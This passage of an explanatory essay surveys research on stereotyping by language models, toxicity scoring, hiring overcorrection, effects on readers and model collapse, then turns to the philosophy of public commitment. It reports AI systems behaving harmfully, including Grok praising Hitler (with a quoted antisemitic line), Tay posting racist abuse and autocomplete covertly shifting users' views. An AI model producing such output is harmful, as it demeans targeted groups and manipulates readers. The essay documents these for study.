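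Bai and colleagues tested eight models with alignment training and found consistent bias on 19 of 21 topics, though on sexual orientation it favored gay people. The test had the models pair words, which is a weakness because "black" has gloomy meanings unrelated to race. The team therefore also tested decisions. GPT-4 wrote short profiles of a Black and a White job candidate, then recommended which should apply to be an executive and which a secretary. It more often recommended the secretary's job to the Black candidate. Decisions showed less bias than word pairings overall, but they still went against marginalized groups more often than chance would predict.

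Newer models often write out intermediate steps before they answer, which developers call reasoning. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) reran the word test with and without reasoning on fifteen stereotypes for which earlier tests had found consistent bias.

| Model family | Average score without reasoning | With reasoning |
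|---|---|---|
| GPT (OpenAI) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini (Google) | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama (Meta) | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The large drop for Claude is more convincing than the one for GPT, because Apsel and Jones switched reasoning on and off in a single Claude model but had to compare two different GPT models. These drops are a real change since Bai's results, and they matter because more and more chatbots reason by default.

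It is less clear why reasoning reduces stereotyped associations. Apsel and Jones also tried words such as "cause", which is neutral in meaning but tends to appear near unpleasant things like damage and illness. Reasoning didn't reduce those associations, so it doesn't simply make a model rely less on which words go together. Perhaps the intermediate steps let the model identify the task as one about stereotypes, and its alignment training then takes effect. If so, reasoning could help less in a hiring task that doesn't look like a test of prejudice. The experiments covered only word pairings, so they didn't test this.

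### Stories in ten languages

The broadest recent test doesn't mention stereotypes to the model at all. Le Jeune and colleagues, most of them at the AI testing company Giskard, had 23 models write about 650,000 short stories in ten languages. Each prompt fixed one attribute of the main character, such as religion or income, along with an everyday situation such as a job interview. The model made up the rest. Other models then extracted the character's remaining attributes from the story, and the researchers looked for pairs that occurred together unusually often. Their measure is called lift:

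lift(a, b) = P(b given a) ÷ P(b).

If 5% of all characters work in finance but 15% of Jewish characters do, the lift is 3. The researchers kept pairs that passed a statistical test and had a lift of at least 2, then asked 247 people in Britain to rate whether these pairs reinforced a harmful stereotype. They counted a pair as harmful if its median rating was at least 4 out of 5.

Every model produced harmful associations, from 20 for MiniMax M2.5 to 45 for Gemini 3 Flash. Twelve of the 23 models linked Jewish characters with finance, and all 23 linked non-binary characters with the arts. More capable models did no better. Roughly half of the harmful associations appeared in at most two of the ten languages. In English, for example, the models tended to portray Latin American immigrants as poorly educated.

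An association can be "harmful" here and still be true. The models linked administrative support jobs with women in all ten languages, and in many countries women hold most of those jobs. Le Jeune and colleagues had no corpus counts to compare with, so their study doesn't establish that the models amplify such associations. It does show that a model can score almost perfectly on BBQ and still stereotype a good deal in ordinary writing. One story about a Jewish banker may be unobjectionable, but it is more of a problem when chatbots that very many people use write the same character in story after story.

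The study also found that telling models not to use stereotypes reduced the number of harmful associations, but asking them for diverse and inclusive characters did not.

### Why a score can mislead

Automated toxicity scores often depend on the speaker or the subject. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of this research, describes a study in which a significant number of prominent American drag queens' Twitter accounts scored as more toxic than those of white nationalists. Some of the error comes from the people who label the training examples. According to the review, raters with more racist beliefs were more likely to call African American English toxic, and raters who learned a tweet's likely dialect were less likely to call it offensive. A developer who relies on such a scorer can lower a model's toxicity score merely by making it avoid the subject of gay people.

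Google's Perspective, which produced the 2020 figures for GPT-2, is being phased out, and platforms are turning to language models instead. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight language models on 300 social media posts containing slurs that the targeted communities sometimes use affectionately among themselves. At least five members of the relevant community had judged each post. None of the models reliably matched these judgments, and all did worst on language that Black communities had reclaimed. Adding explicit definitions to the prompt changed the reasons the models gave more than it changed their decisions.

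Stereotypes also vary from place to place, so translating an English test isn't enough. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", led *SHADES* (Mitchell, Al-Ali and colleagues, 2025), for which native and fluent speakers of 16 languages wrote down 304 stereotypes and marked in which of 37 regions people would recognize each one. In trials, models without alignment training continued these statements with heavily stereotyped and sometimes graphic text, while models with it used more reserved language. But when the team asked five of the models with alignment training whether they agreed with the statements, they got no meaningful answers in Arabic, Bengali, Hindi or Marathi, so this yes-or-no test can't establish much about the models' bias in those languages.

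An average can also hide a model's biases. *Lost in Translation* (Kumar, 2026) compared the probabilities that ten small open models gave to stereotyped sentences and their opposites. The models favored the stereotype in 63% of cases in English and in 51%, close to neutral, in Swahili. Their preferences on individual Swahili sentences were just as far from neutral as in English, but they ran in opposite directions and cancelled out. A model that scores 0.9 on one sentence and 0.1 on another averages 0.5, the same as a model with no preference.

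*From Language to Country to Valence* (Sun, 2026) shows how the reverse can happen with a measure that ignores direction. Each model chose ten times between a stereotyped and an opposite version of a Reddit post, and the score ran from 0 for an even split to 1 for ten identical choices. A model that always chose the opposite version would therefore score 1. A model that chose at random would average about 0.25, because ten random choices usually don't split evenly.

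These tests cover only the groups someone chose to include. Sun compared women with men, White people with Black people and Christians with Muslims. SHADES has almost nothing from sub-Saharan Africa, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge. Le Jeune and colleagues let the models come up with the associations themselves, which partly addresses this, but the list of attributes was fixed, and about 90% of their British raters were White. A stereotype notorious in India but unknown in Britain would probably have passed as harmless, so the study's counts are best read as minimums.

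### When the correction overshoots

Some people object that training against bias creates errors of its own, and Törnberg's study contains a good example. In a second experiment, he varied the first names in otherwise identical short biographies and asked the same 19 models whether the person was hireable. In every model, the rate of yes answers was higher for Arab and Black names than for White ones, by an average of 7.6 and 3.1 percentage points respectively. When researchers send employers matching résumés, applicants with minority names get fewer callbacks, so the models had reversed the usual human bias instead of removing it, which would give a White applicant with the same record reason to complain.

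Törnberg thinks developers probably train hardest against discrimination that auditors can easily find, and the easiest audit is swapping the names on a résumé. He didn't test this explanation. But the same models rated people with Black names 6 points lower on self-discipline, and in the dialect experiment they marked down hireability by 31 points. Le Jeune and colleagues found something similar when they asked models to rate the harm of stereotypes. Compared with human raters, the models slightly overrated the harm of stereotypes about gender, a traditional focus of fairness research, and underrated the harm of those about age, income, education and immigration status.

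The reply is therefore correct about hiring by name, and *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025) documents a similar problem in moderation, where GPT-4o marks harmless comments as toxic. But these cases don't show that developers have trained too much against bias in general, because the same model can overcorrect for an applicant's name and undercorrect for the way the applicant writes. An audit that tested only names would miss the second effect, which is larger.

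### Grok in 2025 and Tay in 2016

Open abuse can also come back abruptly. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to users of Musk's social network, X. On July 8, 2025, it began praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". PinkNews' *Musk's AI firm forced to delete chatbot posts* (2025) quotes a post in which Grok wrote that Hitler would "spot the pattern and handle it decisively". xAI deleted the posts and temporarily restricted Grok to replying with images.

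A few days earlier, over the July 4 weekend, xAI had changed the published instructions that Grok receives before every conversation. The new instructions told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", according to Czopek (2025) in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*. Late that Friday, xAI blamed a different change. It said that an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 had accidentally restored a set of discarded instructions, as quoted by The Post Millennial. According to the company's account in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the update made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones. It was live for 16 hours. xAI said the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", according to KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts*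 (2025). Musk said that Grok had been too compliant with its users.

The explanation fits the timing well. If the model's parameters were the same on Monday and Tuesday, something else must have changed, and Maginative reports that xAI says it fixed the problem by removing the old code and restructuring the system. But an unchanged model can still be part of the cause. The instructions affected how Grok treated the posts it was answering, users supplied the extremist posts, and the model's parameters determined which words were likely to come next. A model that had learned nothing about Nazi admirers could not have imitated them so fluently. Czopek also concluded that Grok's training, the material it draws on, and its instructions probably all contributed. Finding out how much depended on the training would require giving the same instructions and posts to other companies' models.

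Nine years earlier, Microsoft had put Tay, a chatbot that imitated a young American woman, on Twitter. Microsoft promised on Tay's website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. Within 24 hours Tay was posting racist and sexist abuse, and Microsoft took it offline. The company blamed a coordinated effort by some users. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reports that Tay first parroted what people wrote to it and then generated racially charged posts of its own.

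Users therefore played a bigger part in Tay's case. Tay was supposed to learn from the same messages it was answering, and Microsoft's account doesn't mention any instruction to be provocative. According to xAI, other people's posts influenced Grok so much because the company's own software instructed it to treat them in a certain way. Still, Microsoft chose to let a chatbot learn in public from strangers, much as xAI chose to let people's posts on X shape Grok's replies.

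Both companies apologized. Peter Lee, head of Microsoft's research division, wrote that the company was "deeply sorry" for Tay's tweets and, in the same sentence, that the tweets "do not represent who we are or what we stand for".

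## Who is harmed when the text is read

Microsoft's apology for Tay addressed two kinds of damage, to the people who had read the tweets and to the company's own reputation. An abusive sentence can hurt the people who read it, people who never see it, and the company whose name appears beside it. Bender and colleagues described many of these harms in 2021. They fall on different people:

- **Readers who belong to the group described.** The text may insult them, or lead them to expect that others see them the same way.
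- **Other readers.** They may pick up a new stereotype or become surer of one they already held.
- **People whom those readers then treat worse.** An employer may pass over an applicant. Bender and colleagues also worried that extremists could fill recruitment forums with generated posts, so that a newcomer would feel surrounded by like-minded people. The worst harm would then fall on the victims of any violence.
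- **People whom the text names.** An older example in Bender (2024), in *Meaning making with artificial interlocutors and risks of language technology*, involves no language model. Searches for African American-sounding names brought up different advertising copy from searches for white-sounding ones, which cast suspicion on the person whatever the reason for the search. A chatbot can go further and invent an accusation, as in the defamation cases discussed later.
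- **Whoever appears to be the source.** Readers may think worse of a company or person that never chose the words.

Like the electricity supplier's customer, a reader can also be harmed by acting on a false answer, even if the text contains no prejudice. Bender's example is the National Eating Disorder Association, which replaced its helpline in 2023 with a chatbot that soon gave harmful advice.

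### Portrayal and treatment

Researchers often divide harms from biased systems into two types. A *representational harm* occurs when text portrays a group in a demeaning or distorted way, even if nobody acts on it. An *allocational harm* occurs when someone gets less of something, such as a job or a loan, because of the group they belong to. A system can misrepresent a group by including it as well as by leaving it out. *Race and Gender in LLM-Generated Personas* (2025) gives the example of Google's Gemini image generator, which produced pictures of people of color as Nazi soldiers.

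For *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (2025), Guilbeault, Delecourt and Srinivasa Desikan had ChatGPT write 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations, using male and female names matched for popularity, ethnicity and apparent age. On average, the women in the résumés were 1.6 years younger than the men, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.9 fewer years of relevant experience. US census data show no systematic age difference between working men and women. The harm so far is representational, since nobody has lost anything.

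The researchers then had ChatGPT score the résumés from 1 to 100. Older applicants scored higher, and age raised men's scores more than women's. If an employer used these scores to choose whom to interview, the harm would be allocational but probably small, because men apparently gained about 0.04 points more than women per year of age, or 1.6 points over forty years. Among young applicants, women scored higher than men.

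But suppose a woman asks the chatbot to draft her résumé, doesn't check it carefully, and sends a version that understates her experience. The portrayal itself may lose her the interview, even if the employer is fair. The two terms therefore describe effects better than they describe texts, since the same line of a résumé can have both effects.

### Readers who belong to the group

Bender and colleagues named two psychological harms to readers whom a text stereotypes. These are microaggressions, which are small everyday slights, and *stereotype threat*, the fear of being judged by a negative stereotype of your group. Psychologists had reported that this fear lowers test scores, for instance when women are told that a math test measures differences between the sexes.

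This effect on test scores has replicated poorly. A 2005 experiment found that such an introduction lowered the scores of 45 women by 0.82 standard deviations, a large effect. The *Registered Replication Report* repeated it eight times with 1,502 people in total. Among the 822 women, the difference was 0.006 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.14. *Stereotype threat, gender and mathematics attainment* (Inglis and O’Hagan, 2022) found no sign that girls in a British school math contest scored lower when asked about gender before the test instead of after it. Alston, Darity and colleagues found no effect on the performance of Black students at a historically Black university.

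Murphy, in *The Report of Stereotype Threat's Demise Has Been Greatly Exaggerated*, replies that people may feel the fear without it lowering their scores. She expects lower scores only when a test is very hard and matters to the test-taker. She also cites a forthcoming meta-analysis in which the effect on women's math scores has shrunk over time but the effect of stereotypes about Black people's intelligence has not. A commenter on her essay objects that this changes the subject, since the original definition concerned the risk of confirming the stereotype. *On the Limits of Contextual Malleability in Cognitive Performance* asks defenders to specify in advance when the effect should appear, which seems fair.

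For generated text, Murphy's distinction matters more than the dispute over scores. Someone who reads a degrading story about people like herself usually isn't taking a test, and she can be hurt without doing worse at anything. The 2021 paper shouldn't have presented stereotype threat as an established consequence if the term meant lower performance. Its claim that such text can distress people is much more plausible, but there is little direct evidence from generated text.

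The closest evidence concerns trust. *Prejudiced interactions with large language models (LLMs) reduce trustworthiness and behavioral intentions* (Petzel and Sowerby, 2025) reports three experiments in which people saw exchanges where ChatGPT either did or didn't give different salaries by race or gender. Black Americans and women trusted such systems less after seeing the prejudiced exchanges, and lower trust was associated with weaker intentions to use them. White Americans and men were more inclined to use the systems when the output matched their own implicit biases. If these results hold in actual use, biased output could drive away some of the people it describes while the provider keeps its other customers.

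### Experiments on what readers believe

*Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of whether generated stereotypes influence other readers. In four experiments, 782 people looked at photographs of strangers and chose the character traits that fitted their first impression. Earlier raters had scored each trait by how strongly people associate it with men or women. Participants judged 24 faces without advice, then 24 new faces with advice they believed came from an AI. In the last two experiments, with 388 participants, the advice was a description of about 30 words written by GPT-3.5.

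When the descriptions fitted gender stereotypes, participants chose more stereotyped traits than before. When the descriptions went against the stereotypes, participants' original bias reversed. To measure how much bias carried over, the researchers calculated

(average score of traits chosen for men − average for women) ÷ (the same difference in the recommended traits).

This came to 51% in both experiments with stereotyped descriptions, and to 45% and 40%, in the opposite direction, with counter-stereotyped ones. The measure doesn't subtract participants' starting bias, which raises the figure when the advice agrees with it and lowers it when the advice disagrees. These percentages therefore don't establish that stereotypes spread more easily than their opposites.

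The experiment shows that people take a machine's advice about a stranger. It is weaker evidence that they come to think differently about women or men in general. The researchers also chose strongly stereotyped traits for GPT-3.5 to write about, so the results don't show how much ordinary chatbot text would influence readers.

Guilbeault and colleagues did measure beliefs about whole occupations, but they tested the effect of pictures rather than text. They had 459 Americans search Google, some for images of occupations and others, the control group, for unrelated things such as apples. Participants then estimated the average age of people in various occupations. Those who had picked an image of a woman guessed 1.75 years younger than the control group, and those who had picked an image of a man guessed 0.64 years older. The paper also reports a gap of 5.46 years between the two image groups,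 but this is harder to interpret because participants chose their own pictures, and someone who already thought of an occupation as young might have been more likely to pick an image of a woman.

Ordinary generated text can shift opinions even when it is accurate. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) studied 1,912 people who read about a 1919 general strike in Seattle and student protests in 1968. Those who read GPT-4o's default summaries expressed slightly more liberal opinions about the events than those who read Wikipedia. According to Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026), opinions shifted from leaning moderate to leaning somewhat liberal. It is hard to know how general this effect is, because the study covered only two events, both involving left-wing protest.

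The effect seems larger when people write with a model's help. In two experiments with 2,582 people, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* gave participants slanted autocomplete suggestions as they wrote about public issues, including the death penalty and voting by felons (Science News, *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*). Participants' opinions moved towards the assistant's position by nearly half a point on a five-point scale (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). Most participants didn't notice the slant or its influence. Reading the same suggestions as fixed text had a weaker effect, so part of the change probably came from participants putting the assistant's view into their own sentences.

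Writing assistance can also affect what people decide about someone else. The University of Chicago's *Who gets hired, paid and liked* describes an experiment in which evaluators wrote about two candidates, Jennifer and John, with AI suggestions, and then made salary offers. They offered Jennifer less than John both when the suggestions were neutral and when the suggestions stressed her warmth. The gap largely disappeared when the suggestions stressed confidence and analytical ability. Because the gap was there with neutral suggestions, the stereotyped suggestions about warmth can't have created it. The experiment is therefore better evidence that generated wording can reduce unequal treatment than that it causes it.

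### Generated text in later training corpora

Bender and colleagues predicted that the harm would reinforce itself. People publish generated text, crawlers collect it, and later models are trained on it, so a stereotype in one model's output could become part of another model's training corpus.

In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues published an experiment in *Nature* on what happens when this process repeats. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate a new corpus, trained the next model on that corpus, and so on. The models got worse with each round, first losing rare material and eventually producing text that made no sense. By the ninth round, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with different-colored tails. The researchers called this decline *model collapse*. The damage was much smaller when they kept a random tenth of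 the original text in every round.

Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues, responding to a 2023 preprint of this work, showed why the original text matters so much. In a simple statistical model, if each round's data replaces the last, the error grows in proportion to the number of rounds, n. If each round adds its data to everything collected before, the error grows only as

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²,

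which never exceeds about 1.64 times the error of the first round. Experiments with small language models agreed. Developers still have their older crawls, so total collapse is an unlikely future for commercial models.

A stereotype can get stronger without any collapse, however. In the earlier example, "she" follows "the nurse" 80% of the time in the corpus. Suppose each new model learns the proportion in its corpus exactly but writes at a temperature of 0.7, which exaggerates it. Suppose also that part of each new corpus comes from the previous model and the rest from people, who still write "she" 80% of the time. After many rounds, the shares settle as follows.

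| Machine-written part of each new corpus | "She" in the corpus | "She" in the output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 88% |
| 10% | 81% | 89% |
| 50% | 87% | 94% |
| All | approaches 100% | approaches 100% |

Human text stops the association from growing without limit but doesn't return it to its original level. These numbers only illustrate the mechanism. Changing the temperature made little difference in the occupation study described earlier, and alignment training can push the proportions the other way. If a developer's corrections make stories about female surgeons more common, those stories can also enter the next corpus.

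The calculation assumes that people's own writing doesn't change, which may be wrong. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* had people judge whether groups of twelve faces looked more happy or more sad, and their answers were slightly biased. An image-recognition network trained on those answers exaggerated the bias, and new participants who saw the network's answers became more biased themselves. The bias didn't grow like this when participants interacted only with other people. If something similar happens with stereotypes in text, the human-written share of the corpus would gradually become more stereotyped too. Nobody has yet shown this whole loop in commercial language models.

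### How much one more source adds

How much harm generated text adds depends on what the person would have read instead. One objection is that the web was full of stereotypes long before chatbots, so one more system can't add much. For open abuse, the objection is probably right about the leading chatbots. They rarely produce slurs, and someone who asks one of them a question instead of asking an anonymous forum will usually see less abuse.

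The objection is weaker for subtler slants. The history experiment rightly used Wikipedia as the comparison and found a small difference. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users* reports a larger one for shopping. Chatbot summaries changed the sentiment of product reviews in 26.5% of cases, and people were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a summary than after reading the original review. Neither experiment tested stereotypes, so the size of the added harm from stereotypes is still a guess.

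*Artificial Intelligence Is Stereotypically Linked More with Socially Dominant Groups* argues that small effects can still matter when very many people are exposed to them. Guilbeault and colleagues put ChatGPT's audience at more than 400 million people a week in 2025. If biased text changed a decision for one in 10,000 of them, that would be 40,000 decisions a week. This calculation assumes that the effect lasts long enough to influence a decision and that other influences don't cancel it. In the experiments on first impressions, occupations and autocomplete, participants gave their answers during the task or just after it, so these results don't show how long the changes last.

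Prejudices are less likely to cancel out when every source leans the same way. A thousand web pages by different authors contain many prejudices, some of which conflict, and a reader can compare them. Le Jeune and colleagues found more than 1,500 statistically significant associations in stories written by 23 models, and all the models shared many of them. Someone who doubts one chatbot's answer and tries another may therefore get the same stereotype and mistake it for independent confirmation.

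The form of the answer probably matters as well. Bender argues that a list of search results already lends authority to whatever ranks highest, and that a single extracted answer or a chatbot's reply makes the problem worse. An offensive answer from Google can suggest to a reader in the targeted group that "everyone" must think so, while a list at least shows that the pages have different authors.

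*Humanlike AI Can Strengthen Women’s Belief in Sexist Stereotypes* reports four experiments, with 2,774 American adults, on whether a more humanlike chatbot is more convincing. When a chatbot repeated a stereotype about gender and math, politically conservative women rated this stereotype about themselves as more accurate if the chatbot had lifelike features. Liberal women and conservative men showed no such effect, though a different stereotype that liberals are more inclined to believe indirectly influenced liberal women. The effect depended on how much of a mind the women perceived in the chatbot and how much they trusted it.

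## Public commitment: being on record as having said something

The harms described so far depend on what people believe or do after reading a text. Whether anyone has to answer for the text is a separate matter. Suppose a human employee of the electricity supplier tells a customer that cancelling is free. Even a customer who doesn't believe her can ask how she knows, and can complain if the next bill includes a fee. The employee is on record as having said that cancelling is free, and she has to answer for it whatever she believes. Philosophers and linguists call this a *public commitment*.

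### What a commitment consists of

The idea goes back to Charles Sanders Peirce, who compared asserting something to signing a contract. Marsili, in *The definition of assertion*, makes it more exact by separating two duties. A speaker commits to a proposition by doing something that makes the speaker both

- *accountable* for it, so that other people may criticize or penalize the speaker if it is false, and
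- *discursively responsible* for it, so that the speaker has to show that it is true, or take it back, when someone legitimately asks "How do you know?"

An ordinary assertion brings both duties, but each can exist without the other. Marsili imagines a man at a dinner who bets that two absent colleagues are in bed together, though he never invited one of them and had begged the other to stay at the office and do his paperwork. If someone asks how he knows, he can reply that he was only guessing, but his colleagues may still blame him when they find out. By contrast, someone who agrees to defend an absurd thesis for the sake of argument has to give reasons for it, but nobody may blame her if it is false.

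Commitment differs from belief because a liar is committed to something she doesn't believe, and people believe things they have never told anyone. It also differs from intention. Bart Geurts, whose theory is described below, holds that people can be committed to something without suspecting it.

Venant and Asher (2015), in *Dynamics of Public Commitments in Dialogue*, give the example of a woman who asks a man "Did you eat all of my cookies?" while knowing that he did and will probably lie. His answer won't change her mind, but it will put him on record, and she can confront him with it later.

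Commitment does not depend on belief, which makes it a useful idea for generated text. One can ask whether someone is on record as having said what a language model wrote without first settling whether the model believes anything.

### How challenges and withdrawals change the record

In his book *Fallacies* (1970), the philosopher Charles Hamblin gave each participant in a dialogue a *commitment store*, a set of statements to which each assertion adds its content. Others can reconstruct this store from what the participant says and does, and Douglas Walton contrasts it with commitment understood as a state of mind.

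*Dialethic Dialogue* (1998) sets out rules for a later system of this kind. A statement normally goes into both participants' stores, because a listener who doesn't object counts as agreeing. If the listener challenges the statement, it comes out of the listener's store but stays in the speaker's. The speaker must then withdraw it, give an acceptable reason, or show that it follows from things the challenger has already accepted. The table applies these rules to the employee and the customer. It lists only statements, although the system stores challenges too.

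| Move | Employee's store | Customer's store |
|---|---|---|
| The employee says that cancelling is free | Free | Free |
| The customer asks why | Free | Empty |
| *Either* the employee answers that the contract is over a year old | Free; over a year old; if over a year old, then free | Over a year old; if over a year old, then free |
| *Or* the employee withdraws the statement | Empty | Empty |

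A commitment store may contain contradictions. If the employee says on Monday that cancelling is free and on Tuesday that it isn't, she is on record as having said both until someone demands that she resolve the conflict.

The withdrawal in the last row of the table ends the employee's duty to defend the statement, but it doesn't put everything back as it was, since the customer may have cancelled in the meantime. Lascarides and Asher (2008), in *Agreement and Disputes in Dialogue*, keep a fuller record, in which each new utterance extends the representation of the dialogue and never revises it, even when a speaker denies something said earlier. A theory of who should answer for a false statement needs this history as well as the current store, since people act on statements before anyone corrects them. Deleting a text also isn't the same as withdrawing it. When xAI deleted Grok's posts about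 Hitler, readers could no longer see them, but they could learn only from the company's later statements that it didn't stand by them.

### From formal dialogues to a social relation

Hamblin's stores belonged to formal games with fixed rules. The philosopher Robert Brandom applied a similar idea to assertion in general in a 1983 article and a 1994 book. In his account, a speaker who asserts something undertakes to justify it when challenged. Schlangen (2025), in *Meaningful Interaction with Unreal Speakers?*, quotes Brandom's view that to be committed in this way "is to have a certain social status". People have this status because members of their community treat one another as having it, much as they treat someone as owing money.

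Brandom also asks whether a speaker was *entitled* to make an assertion. An employee who guesses the cancellation fee is committed to her answer without being entitled to it. Entitlement can come from someone else. If the customer tells a neighbor that cancelling is free and the neighbor asks how he knows, he can refer the neighbor to the employee. This works only if someone at the end of the chain can give a reason.

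Lascarides and Asher, in *Agreement, Disputes and Commitments in Dialogue* (2009), give each speaker a separate set of commitments and define agreement as whatever follows from both sets. These include commitments to how sentences connect, which speakers often leave unstated. In an example from Venant and Asher, someone says that a colleague isn't coming to a meeting and then that it's been cancelled. A listener takes the cancellation to be the reason for the colleague's absence and objects that the colleague is ill. The speaker replies that she meant the meeting was cancelled because the colleague isn't coming. No word in her original remark expressed either connection. Venant and Asher still think the listener wasn't wrong to hold her to the connection he inferred, so a speaker doesn't have sole authority over what she is on record as having said.

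Geurts (2019) defines a commitment as a relation between a speaker, a hearer and a proposition. As Harris explains the definition in *Intention and commitment in speech acts* (2019), the speaker is committed to the hearer to act consistently with the proposition being true. The hearer may then act on it too, and may hold the speaker responsible for the consequences if it turns out to be false. A customer who cancels because of what the employee said is in this position.

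Geurts adds that a commitment exists only if the hearer accepts that the speaker has made it. *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024), his entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes accepting a commitment from agreeing with the statement. If Fred says he saw a squirrel on the roof, Barney can doubt it and still accept that Fred is committed to having seen one. But if a man offers to mow the lawn and his wife answers that he must be joking, he hasn't made a promise she can hold him to.

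Geurts designed the theory for conversations between people who know who is speaking, and he notes that it fits other settings less well. A television newsreader addresses millions of strangers, so it is unclear to whom she is committed. When someone receives an anonymous fan letter, it is unclear who is committed to the recipient. A chatbot's reply is more like the fan letter, because it is clearly addressed to the customer but it is unclear who, if anyone, is speaking.

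### What someone said and what others conclude

Bender uses a scheme from a textbook that she and Alex Lascarides published in 2019. It separates three layers of meaning:

1. **Standing meaning** is what the words and grammar provide by themselves.
2. **Public commitments** are what the speaker is on record as having said. A listener works them out from the standing meaning, common sense and the way the sentence connects with what came before.
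3. **Further consequences** are whatever people go on to conclude, feel or do. Linguists call these *perlocutionary* consequences.

A sign that reads "Dogs must be carried" shows why the first layer isn't enough. Grammatically, it could mean that everybody must bring a dog and carry it. Common sense rules this out, so whoever put up the sign is committed only to the rule that people with dogs must carry them.

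In the textbook's example of the other layers, a woman wonders aloud whether to take an umbrella and asks whether it is raining. Her companion says yes. She concludes that her companion thinks she should take the umbrella, and the companion replies, "I didn't say that." The word "yes" commits the companion to the claim that it is raining only because it answers a question about rain. The advice to take the umbrella is the woman's own inference, even if it is sensible, so it belongs to the third layer.

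The line between the second and third layers isn't always clear. Venant and Asher describe someone who says that the shop will be closed by the time he gets back from his piano lesson, and then that there is no more beer. His companion refuses to get him any. He protests that he never asked, and she insists that he did. Venant and Asher treat the remark as ambiguous between a plain statement and a request, and point out that speakers can use such ambiguity to avoid a commitment.

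Because of this distinction, a theory of commitment also covers only some of the bias described earlier. A reader of many generated stories in which Jewish characters work in finance might conclude that Jewish people generally do, but no single story commits anyone to that claim. Most covert bias works this way. A provider may well have a duty to reduce it, but that duty would have to rest on the text's consequences, because nobody is on record as having stated the stereotype.

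### Answering a question accepts what it takes for granted

Some stereotypes go on record even though no sentence states them, because they are *presuppositions*, things that a sentence or question takes for granted. Bender (2024), in *Meaning making with artificial agents, synthetic media, and pollution*, gives the example "When did you stop smoking?" Anyone who answers with a date accepts that they used to smoke, so someone who never smoked has to reject the question. The rules in *Dialethic Dialogue* formalize this link by pairing every question of the form "What is the F?" with the statement that there is an F.

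Presuppositions matter less when the question is merely confused. Bender cites a 2021 paper on question-answering whose title includes the question "Which Linguist Invented the Lightbulb?" A system that named a linguist would mislead the reader about who invented the lightbulb but probably wouldn't insult anyone.

Bender's own main example is worse. Somebody asked Google which language was the ugliest in India, and Google displayed the answer "Kannada", a major language of southern India, above the search results. Bender took the screenshot from the Twitter account of P. C. Mohan, an Indian member of parliament. She finds two commitments in this exchange. By answering at all, Google committed itself to there being a language that people recognize as the ugliest. By answering "Kannada", it also committed itself to Kannada being that language. Substituting another language would have changed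 only the second commitment.

A filter that examined only the answer could easily miss the problem, because the name of a language isn't offensive. The insult comes from combining the name with the question. The same is true of Bender's companion example, where someone asked about the headgear that terrorists wear. Naming an ordinary garment accepts that terrorists have a characteristic headdress, and so casts suspicion on everyone who wears it.

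People take on commitments even when they make claims about matters of taste, so Google could have committed itself to something true or false even if ugliness is such a matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats "Rembrandt was a great painter" and "Dancing is a sin" the same way as a claim about the height of Mont Blanc, since people call all of them true or false and hold one another to them. Someone who announces that Kannada is the ugliest language can expect its speakers to ask for a justification.

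A better objection is that Google was only passing on text from a web page. That would be a good defense of an ordinary list of links, which offers pages that match the words of a question without accepting what the question assumes, but it is a weaker defense of an answer box. In the umbrella example, "yes" commits the speaker to the claim that it is raining because "yes" is an answer, and Google likewise chose to present the page's text as an answer.

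By Marsili's definition, to assert something, a speaker has to put it into words and present it as true. A speaker can therefore be committed to a presupposition without asserting it. On this view, Google never asserted that some language is the ugliest, but it would still have to defend the idea if challenged, because it couldn't consistently stand by its answer while denying that any language is the ugliest.

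Declining to answer a question doesn't always reject its presupposition. In BBQ's question about the grandfather and his grandson, the right answer is that there isn't enough information. That answer avoids the stereotype about age but leaves open that one of them was uncomfortable with technology. Similarly, replying to the question about India that there isn't enough information to say which language is the ugliest would still suggest that more information could settle it. High scores on BBQ therefore don't show that a model will reject a question whose assumption is false.

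### Quoted pages and generated sentences

In the Kannada case, Google displayed words that someone else had written. Bender divides the responsibility for such *snippets*, the short extracts that a search engine takes from web pages. In March 2020 she searched for "urgent care nurse line" to help an older relative with a medical question. Google showed extracts about two services. One turned out to be only for enrolled patients, and the other to handle questions about insurance benefits. She wasted time on hold with the wrong service.

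The organizations that published the pages were committed to their text, read in its full context, while Google was committed to the claim that the extracts answered her question. Every sentence on those pages may have been true, in which case only Google's commitment was false. In another of Bender's examples, Google answered a question with demeaning text about Native Americans from a page of the US Library of Congress. The library was committed to the text in its original context and Google to the claim that it answered the question, so both had something to defend.

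When a language model generates a sentence freely, the sentence has no source page. Bender calls this "untethered" generation and asks which person or organization would want to be accountable for text whose specific content they don't control. Probably few would. But if Brandom is right that commitment is a status people give one another, a company's wishes don't settle whether it is committed, just as a debtor's wishes don't settle whether he owes money. The next section discusses whether providers have in fact taken on this commitment.

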